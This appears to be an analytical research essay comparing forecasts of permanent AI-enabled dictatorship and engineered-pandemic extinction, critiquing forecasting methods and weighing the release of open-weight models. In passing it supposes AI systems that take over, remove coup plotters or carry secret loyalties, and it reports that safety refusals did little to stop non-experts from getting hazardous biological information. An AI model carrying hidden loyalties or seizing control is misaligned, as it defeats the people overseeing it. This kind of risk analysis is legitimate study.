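The conversion makes no sense for some rows. The AI expert panel forecast how many large economies would be authoritarian in a single year, and a country can stop being authoritarian as well as become so. Saeri and colleagues' 18% by 2030 would become 98% over a century, but that figure reflects how freely their experts used high numbers more than it reflects the risk by 2125.

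### Why the dictatorship and pandemic figures don't match

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out in the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the probability of a catastrophe is always the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity. Changing the minimum changes the probability. Researchers haven't agreed on that minimum. The review *Extinction of the human species* says that global catastrophic risks have no single crisp definition and that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction.

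For pandemics, the thresholds can at least be ordered by death toll, which shows what must be true for two estimates to be consistent. If the chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths is 26% a century, the superforecasters' extinction estimate implies that about 1 in 2,000 such epidemics would end humanity, the biorisk experts' estimate implies 1 in 20, and Ord's implies 1 in 8. These fractions are crude because they combine estimates from different groups of people about slightly different events.

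Nobody can do the same division for dictatorship. Dividing 80,000 Hours' 0.3% by Davidson's 10% would give the fraction of American coups that become permanent only if every permanent regime began with an American coup, which neither of them believes. No survey or tournament in the table had the same people estimate the chances of a coup, a generation of dictatorship and permanent rule.

Permanence is a further difficulty because nobody can observe it. Tournament organisers can count deaths after five years, but Caplan's regime could arise at any time in the next thousand years and must then last another thousand, so a judge might have to wait two thousand years to score his forecast. Deciding whether a regime is a dystopia also takes a moral judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) worry in *Existential Risk Assessment*, a reply to Baum, that people use terms like "existential catastrophe"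 in both value-laden and value-free senses. Extinction can be defined by a headcount, but whether a stable, prosperous world under one ruling family has lost its potential depends on what that potential was supposed to be.

Forecasters of coups also have to specify a place, because the probability is very different for the United States, the ten largest economies and the whole world. Forecasters of engineered pandemics don't have to, because a contagious pathogen crosses borders on its own.

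The estimates also differ in how much they assume people will do to prevent the outcome. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI risk (described below) gives the example of asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction from one is about zero, but people still need to deflect them. So the useful number leaves out human countermeasures. Leaving them out is easy for asteroids, but the reader doubts that anyone can describe a world without countermeasures for AI, because companies work on control as part of making a product that sells. Saeri and colleagues did ask for probabilities with no new measures, while Davidson's 10% allows for the world imposing checks in time, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

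Some events could belong in either half of the table, or in neither. A coup that ends with the AI removing the plotter could count as dictatorship or as AI takeover, and a virus that an AI system releases could count as a pandemic or as an AI catastrophe. Adding the rows would therefore count some futures twice.

Finally, the evidence is uneven. Forecasters of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths can start from records of past outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attempted attacks, and forecasters of coups have an even better record, but forecasters of permanent rule have no record to start from.

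We can learn slightly more from the absence of a permanent world dictatorship in history than from the absence of human extinction. If a plague had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, a bias that researchers call the anthropic shadow. A world dictatorship would have left people alive to record it, so its absence is evidence that such regimes were hard to build with past technology, though it is poor evidence about how hard they would be to build with AI.

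### Why more pandemic figures aren't better ones

The pandemic estimates are more numerous and were made more carefully. Researchers defined the events, set dates and recruited dozens of people to estimate the probabilities. They then showed participants each other's arguments and, in some cases, asked them to estimate again. Nobody has done this for permanent dictatorship, where the figures come from an economist's chapter, a careers website and a comment on a forum post.

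Careful questioning can draw out what people believe, but it can't supply facts that nobody has. In the 2022 tournament, the most elaborate exercise so far, the two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen still differed by a factor of a hundred. Calculation doesn't help much either. Critics and defenders of research that makes influenza more transmissible both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to a review of 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*).

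The way a researcher questions experts can also affect their answers. In 2018 David Manheim interviewed specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and at first they disputed that this could happen. He told them about other natural catastrophes, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why disease was different, and asked what properties such a disease would need. After that he got usable numbers and a fair amount of agreement, and only one expert still called it impossible. Beard and colleagues count this as better elicitation, and perhaps it was, since "impossible" is rarely a considered estimate. But asking experts why something can't happen, and never why it won't, is likely to raise their estimates.

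### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The best-known attack on these probabilities is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor. It covers only human extinction from AI. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise but object to governments acting on the results. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, a sensible reader would ask for their evidence. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept, especially when the burden falls mainly on some of them, as with restrictions on the open release of AI models.

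Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a number in only three ways. One is induction from a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, where the choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%. Philip Tetlock has argued that even an event as unusual as a Greek exit from the euro belongs to several reference classes, such as failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

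Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts one by one. Estimates of asteroid risk come close to this. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no such theory for technology and politics.

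That leaves personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the spread of opinion in the 2022 tournament. On extinction from AI by 2100, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, and attempt to prove, that forecasters' records on everyday questions can't be used to tell who is right about tiny probabilities.

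Imagine forecasters F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does too, but never reports less than 1%, so G wildly overestimates anything with a chance of one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. F's average advantage per question is around ε² with the logarithmic score, another rule that rewards honest forecasts, and around ε³ with the Brier score. Chance makes scores vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. To be sure that F's better average isn't luck, a judge would need roughly

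1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions with the logarithmic score

1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion questions with the Brier score

They conclude that nobody could detect systematic overestimation of rare events from a track record.

This is too strong, because their trillion depends on F and G answering different questions. Suppose both answer the same ones. Their scores are then identical except where the true probability is below 1%, and the luck they share cancels out. F's average advantage on the Brier score is ε³/3 per question, and the variance of the difference between their scores is about ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, F needs about

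1.645² × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000 questions

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. Only about 800 of them would have true probabilities below 1%, and a judge who could pick out such questions could skip the rest. So a patient organiser could catch G, at least on rare events that resolve quickly. Still, the 2022 tournament had answers to 38 of its questions by mid-2025. For the forecasters behind the extinction figures, Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice.

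They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who worry about extinction are more likely to study AI safety or forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that happens and only a mild one for assigning 1% to an event that doesn't, so an unsure forecaster has reason to lean upwards. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to lean downwards, but set those aside because they think the people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a political position, and it doesn't show that the estimates are biased upwards overall.

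Their argument is strongest against estimates of permanent rule and of extinction by disease, because neither has a reference class. It is much weaker against estimates of a 2028 epidemic with 100,000 deaths, because the record of accidents and attacks provides a starting point, though a poor one. For coups, the reference class is large, but AI might make it obsolete.

### Replies to them

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She says everyone makes claims about the future, and words are a worse way to make them than numbers. When 23 NATO officers wrote down what phrases such as "almost certainly" meant to them, the probabilities they gave varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible",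 which is itself an estimate in words.

She also thinks forecasts without a clear reference class can be useful because they change over time. On 15 December 2021, the day Foreign Policy wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't move on Ukraine, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of what forecasters can do with a flow of news and a question that resolves in weeks, but the estimates for 2100 have neither.

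An invented example in the same piece shows how easily tiny probabilities go wrong. Hickman imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the AI risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs can't all hold. The cyberattack route alone contributes

1% × 0.1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

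which is already ten times the starting figure. Hickman's slip partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that most people can handle such numbers. (They mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described her 15% chance of AI doom as techno-optimistic.) It also supports Hickman, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had said "very unlikely" each time.

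Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events on similar grounds in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He adds that a probability isn't meant to show how much its author knows. We assign a 50% chance of heads to both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, and anyone who wants to know the evidence behind an estimate can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but object that governments don't ask and treat guesses expressed as percentages like measurements.

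Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* addresses the missing reference class by collecting past cases that people have compared with the arrival of superhuman AI. He argues that these cases are a reasonable starting point on some accounts of forecasting, though he concedes that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The list helps forecasters who don't know where to begin, but they still have to choose among the cases by judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor said was the problem.

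The strongest reply came from a reader who accepted nearly everything in the essay. If the forecasts are unreliable, the reader asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk"? Not knowing the size of the risk doesn't favour either policy. Baum suggests putting numbers on a risk only when its size would change the decision. An action that reduces the risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask for policies that are compatible with a range of estimates.

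### How far to trust each method

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating such hazards on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness of results. They call these ratings informal. Every method scored low on at least one criterion. Their categories only roughly match the estimates for dictatorship and pandemics.

| Method | Examples | Rigour | Dealing with uncertainty |
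|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | Caplan, Ord, Althaus | Low to medium | Very low |
| Simple models and chains | Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Righetti, 80,000 Hours | Low | Low |
| Surveys | 2008 conference, the 46 experts | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | 2022 tournament, Saeri and colleagues | Medium to high | Medium |

Baum noticed that the methods with the best results were the hardest to use. Beard and colleagues accept this, but say researchers could easily improve both the results and the ease of use.

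Personal judgement deserves the least trust. About 45% of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied on it or on other people's opinions, including every source on AI. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how sure they should be, but few of the estimators reported having done any, and people who have publicly given an estimate are prone to overconfidence. Caplan's 5% and Ord's 1 in 30 are best read as the considered opinions of two well-informed people. If someone claimed that either figure should be ten times lower, a reader would have no way to refute the claim.

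Chain estimates are more useful as arguments to examine than as figures to quote. Righetti's is the best because he gave every factor a range and simulated the result. Multiplying all the extreme values together would have exaggerated the uncertainty, as Beard and colleagues warn, because several unlikely extremes rarely occur at once. The steps in the 80,000 Hours chain have no data behind them, so it is closer to three personal judgements than to a model. Its result changed by a factor of 100 within a few months, so it should be treated as uncertain by about that much.

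Surveys reduce the influence of any one odd opinion if people's mistakes differ. But the median chance of a disaster multiplied by the median chance that it then causes extinction may not equal the median chance of extinction, so readers can't safely derive one survey answer from others. The 2008 conference survey is no longer useful. The 2025 survey of 46 experts is the most useful one here, mainly because it asked about a specific year and a countable death toll.

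Structured discussion is the method most likely to reflect informed opinion. In 2013 Tonn and Stiefel, in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, found that no estimate of human extinction rested on a rigorous and suitable method. Beard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that superforecasters hadn't yet tried to predict extinction and that nobody had used a Delphi study to quantify existential risk. Researchers have since done both, and the estimates still differ widely. This is unsurprising, because structured questioning can measure uncertainty without reducing it. Superforecasters are also much less accurate about events more than twelve months away, which include almost everything in the table. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* calls the 2022 tournament the most rigorous attempt at a combined forecast, but its author admits that reading the results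 didn't change his or her own, much higher estimate for AI.

### Many estimates, few independent ones

Averaging the estimates helps only if their errors are independent. Aird warns at the top of his spreadsheet that they probably aren't, since many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or worked together. In the post that introduced the spreadsheet, *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), he bets that most of his readers have met the 2008 conference survey's figure for extinction, and says that figure helped change his own career. He worries about anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they hear, and about information cascades, in which each person treats the others' agreement as evidence. He expected Ord's table to replace the survey as the source that everyone quotes. To counter this, he collected as many estimates as possible, so that people would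 be anchored in different directions, and offered a blank copy of the spreadsheet for those who wanted to record their own guesses first.

The pandemic estimates in the table are connected. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest figure, 2%, from the 2008 survey. Pamlin and Armstrong drew on other people's published estimates. Ord worked at the institute that ran the 2008 conference. Righetti helped write both the study of 46 experts and the trial that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more such connections, because forecasters who win prizes by predicting each other's answers can now start from the medians published by the 2022 tournament.

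A little arithmetic shows how much it matters. If n estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 estimates and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the answer is 1.9.

There are only two estimates to average for a lasting world dictatorship, Caplan's 5% and one from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours quotes Caplan's estimate beside its own figure, which it revised to be much closer to his after readers commented.

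## What the estimates say about releasing open weights

Anyone deciding whether to allow an open-weight release needs to know how much it would change each risk. Nearly all the published figures estimate how large a risk is, and the same figure is compatible with a large change or with none. A forecaster who estimates a risk has to guess, at least implicitly, whether powerful models will have open weights. Let r be the forecaster's probability that they will, P₁ the probability of the disaster if they do, and P₀ its probability if they don't. The published estimate is then

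r × P₁ + (1 − r) × P₀

The biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen. This estimate doesn't show how much they thought releasing open weights would change the risk. Suppose they put the chance of release at 50% (an invented figure). They could have reached 1% by believing that the risk was 1% with or without release, or that it was 1.9% with release and 0.1% without. Release adds nothing to the risk in the first case and 1.8 percentage points in the second.

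### The break-even condition

Counting only permanent dictatorship and extinction by pandemic, release is the better choice when

fall in lock-in probability × badness of lock-in > rise in extinction probability × badness of extinction

Let b be the badness of lock-in divided by the badness of extinction. Release is then better when the fall in the probability of lock-in, multiplied by b, is greater than the rise in the probability of extinction. The value of b is a moral judgement, so it can't come from a forecast. Someone who expects a benevolent ruler and great abundance might set b close to zero, while someone who expects fanatics to cause enormous suffering indefinitely would set it above 1.

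Here is an illustration with invented effects. Suppose release removes a tenth of the dictatorship risk and adds a tenth to the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics. With 0.3% for dictatorship and 1% for extinction, and b equal to 1, the ratio of benefit to cost is

(0.3% × 0.1) ÷ (1% × 0.1) = 0.3

| Dictatorship | Extinction from engineered pathogens | Benefit ÷ cost if b = 1 | Release is better if b is above |
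|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (80,000 Hours) | 1% (biorisk experts) | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.3% (80,000 Hours) | 0.01% (superforecasters) | 30 | 0.033 |
| 10% (Davidson) | 1% (biorisk experts) | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% (Davidson) | 0.01% (superforecasters) | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Release looks better in three of the four rows, but that offers little reassurance. Davidson's 10% is for a coup in one country, which the country might later reverse, so it shouldn't be compared with extinction. If one such coup in ten led to permanent rule (another invented figure), his 10% would become 1%, and the ratios in the last two rows would fall to 1 and 100. The estimates also cover different periods, from about 30 years to a century.

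The two tenths matter even more, because they cancel only if they are equal, and nobody has shown that they are. The 46 experts surveyed in early 2025 thought that some advances in AI would multiply the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic by five, an increase of 400% rather than 10%. If open weights caused an increase of that size, and it applied to extinction as well, the expected harm from release would be 40 times higher. The four ratios would become 0.0075, 0.75, 0.25 and 25, and release would do more harm than good in three rows out of four. But the experts were estimating the effect of better AI in general, so this probably overstates the harm from open weights.

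The two dangers also affect each other. An engineered epidemic might lead governments to demand much more surveillance, or to merge in the way Caplan fears. Suppose release adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a large engineered epidemic this century, and such an epidemic adds 0.3 points to the chance of permanent dictatorship (both invented). The indirect effect is

10% × 0.3% = 0.03%

This equals the whole benefit in the first row, a tenth of 0.3%, so on balance open weights would not have reduced the chance of dictatorship.

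A fuller calculation would add milder outcomes, such as epidemics that humanity survives and coups that fail after a decade. It would also add ordinary benefits such as innovation, competition and transparency.

### Would open weights make a power grab harder?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much open weights lower the chance of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. Davidson gave AXRP one probability for the United States, not separate ones for worlds with and without open models. The tenth in the illustration is therefore a placeholder, and open weights may even raise the chance.

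There is a reasonable argument that releasing open weights reduces the risk of concentrated power. One of the three dangers Davidson describes is a small group with sole access to the most capable AI, and publishing a model weakens that group's advantage. Opposition parties, courts and journalists could use the model to work out what a leader was planning and how to resist. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that open models let more people do research without relying on a handful of rich companies, which makes an inordinate concentration of power less likely.

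Open models might also help indirectly. According to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post from June 2025, they make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would help prevent coups. They also let researchers outside the companies freely retrain a model and inspect its internals, which lowers the risk of AI takeover. But according to the post, open models could also increase these dangers in other ways, for instance by helping outsiders make AI more capable.

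Autocrats can also download open-weight models. Davidson considered whether American companies should refuse to sell AI to countries at high risk of a coup, or sell them versions with guardrails against use in a coup. He worried that refusing would only delay their access, because China would eventually build powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies. Releasing open weights removes that delay, and users can strip out the guardrails. CSET thought open models might benefit democracies more than their adversaries because the open ecosystem was mainly in the United States and allied countries. That no longer described the ecosystem well by 2026, when some of the best open-weight models came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI.

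Access to a model also gives citizens little protection against a leader whose power comes from what his AI controls. Davidson thinks a president could stage a coup with robot soldiers that obey only him, even without an exceptional AI to plan it. Citizens might have an equally good model at home that could advise them, but they couldn't install it on the army's robots, and it would have no legal authority or weapons.

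Computing power further limits what people can do with open weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year. A single user can run a capable model, but a ruler with data centres could run far more copies of a newer one. A few large companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and publishing weights doesn't redistribute any of it.

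Policies other than releasing weights could provide some of the same protection. Forethought's countermeasures include sharing access to AI capabilities, which needn't mean publishing weights. Davidson talks about choosing which bodies should have access. He also thinks two separate companies would bring many of the benefits, because each could check the other's models for secret loyalties. One company's AI might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down.

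Open weights should matter most when one developer is far ahead and no closed competitor can keep it in check. But open models would also be far behind then, unless the leader published its own, which a leader planning a coup wouldn't do. I think it would be too generous to these arguments to assume that open weights have a large effect in every situation.

Releasing open weights probably reduces risk modestly where courts and the press still work, and it could increase risk in countries that are already autocracies.

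### Would they make a pandemic more likely?

On this side there is at least an established method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the method:

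1. Specify the threat, including who the attacker is.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of how much releasing weights adds to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to 2024 was not sufficient to show how much open weights add to the risk of misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They found that earlier studies often disagreed because they covered different steps in assessing that risk and made different assumptions.

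Researchers have since worked out some of the steps for biology. Righetti specifies the attacker and estimates the existing risk. But he estimates the increase from 0.15% to 1.0% a year by comparing AI that has certain abilities with AI that lacks them, not open weights with closed ones.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to the fourth step. Its participants used closed models with the safety classifiers turned off, which roughly imitates an open model whose user has removed the safeguards. The models gave no clear benefit. Because the trial was small, this only weakly suggests that an open release of a mid-2025 model would have added little to what an untrained person could do. The result is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

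How much risk open weights add depends on how well companies safeguard their closed models. Scale AI found that refusals did little to stop non-experts from getting the information they wanted, and Guerra's team at RAND found the open-weight models it tested quite comparable to the best closed ones. If closed models give out as much information as these results suggest, releasing open weights adds little risk. But the added risk grows as companies improve their safeguards, because an attacker then gains more by switching to an open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that several of Amodei's proposed defences rely on keeping bad actors away from powerful AI, and that nobody can do this with a model running on the user's own hardware.

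The only survey figure that involves closing weights is the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% a year in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which combines closed weights with jailbreaking safeguards and DNA screening. If none of these measures does harm, closing the weights can account for at most

1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points a year

The true figure could be close to zero, and the upper limit applies only if AI has enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus.

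*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that much stricter screening of DNA orders would reduce the marginal risk from open weights, and that sufficiently advanced biodefence would eventually remove it. The paper predicts that the danger will grow until then, as people design worse viruses and the knowledge spreads, and that openly releasing models that can easily help people make bioweapons would cause many deaths. It assumes that keeping such models closed would prevent most of these deaths, which the evidence on refusals calls into question.

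### What the lag behind closed models changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. They measured ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

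Four months is a fairly generous estimate, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples used to measure uncertainty. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. By that stricter test, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had passed GPT-5 from August 2025 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

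The lag gives companies and governments several months' warning of what a closed model can do before anyone can download an equivalent. For pandemics, that may be long enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine in the ordinary way. Even software defenders can struggle to keep up. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

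The pace of open development also limits what one company can achieve by holding back. Suppose the abilities in Righetti's scenario reach attackers only through open weights, and one company's release supplies them three months before another open model would have done (invented assumptions). The release then adds

(1.0% − 0.15%) × 3/12 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

to the chance of an epidemic. A rule that kept every such model closed for five years would avoid about 4 points. The estimate for a single release is therefore no guide to the value of a general ban, and a ban in one country would achieve much less if developers elsewhere continued to publish.

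Epoch's figure probably overstates how much open models would help prevent a dictatorship. Epoch can only measure models with enough public test results, and closed companies don't always release their most capable models. A chief executive planning a coup would use the unreleased ones. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months over the public might also be decisive.

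### How people have used the numbers

The best-known participants in the dispute of summer 2026, including Amodei and the companies that signed the open letter, mostly argued without giving numerical estimates. Such estimates appear more often in research and on blogs.

The Forecasting Research Institute cites the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% as a sign that safeguards can work. The experts did not say that closing models alone would produce this fall.

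Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are safe and open ones aren't, the lag will give people about six months to prepare for an attempted takeover by an open model, and that defenders will have the advantage afterwards. It finds human misuse more troubling. Six months' warning is less useful against a virus than against a misbehaving program. The post also takes the caution of Anthropic's Claude Fable model as a sign of how worried the company is about bioterrorism.

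Critics of restrictions have questioned the assumed number of attackers. In the discussion of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, one reader recalled a contest the security writer Bruce Schneier ran to collect ideas for cheap and highly destructive terrorist attacks. The contest produced plenty of ideas, but terrorists haven't carried them out. The post's author agreed that the shortage of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially. Righetti's estimate already allows for it.

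Davidson told AXRP that preventing release might become necessary past a certain point or might never be, depending on how far closed models were ahead, how quickly defences arrived, and what else an attacker needed. He left this open although he ranks coups above biological attacks, which might suggest favouring release. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk framework, reject the use of extinction probabilities to justify restrictions on open models. Their objection applies equally to defending release by quoting a 10% chance of a coup.

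*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes allowing more openness as developers demonstrate safety, rather than choosing between open and closed. This would give regulators evidence about the harm from release, because developers can test whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but they have no comparable test for the harm from keeping a model closed. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* describes that harm in the case of Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for strengthening the defences of critical organisations before deploying a model with much better hacking abilities. The scheme was a sensible precaution, but it also let a few private actors decide who could use a strategically important technology and who could prepare for it.
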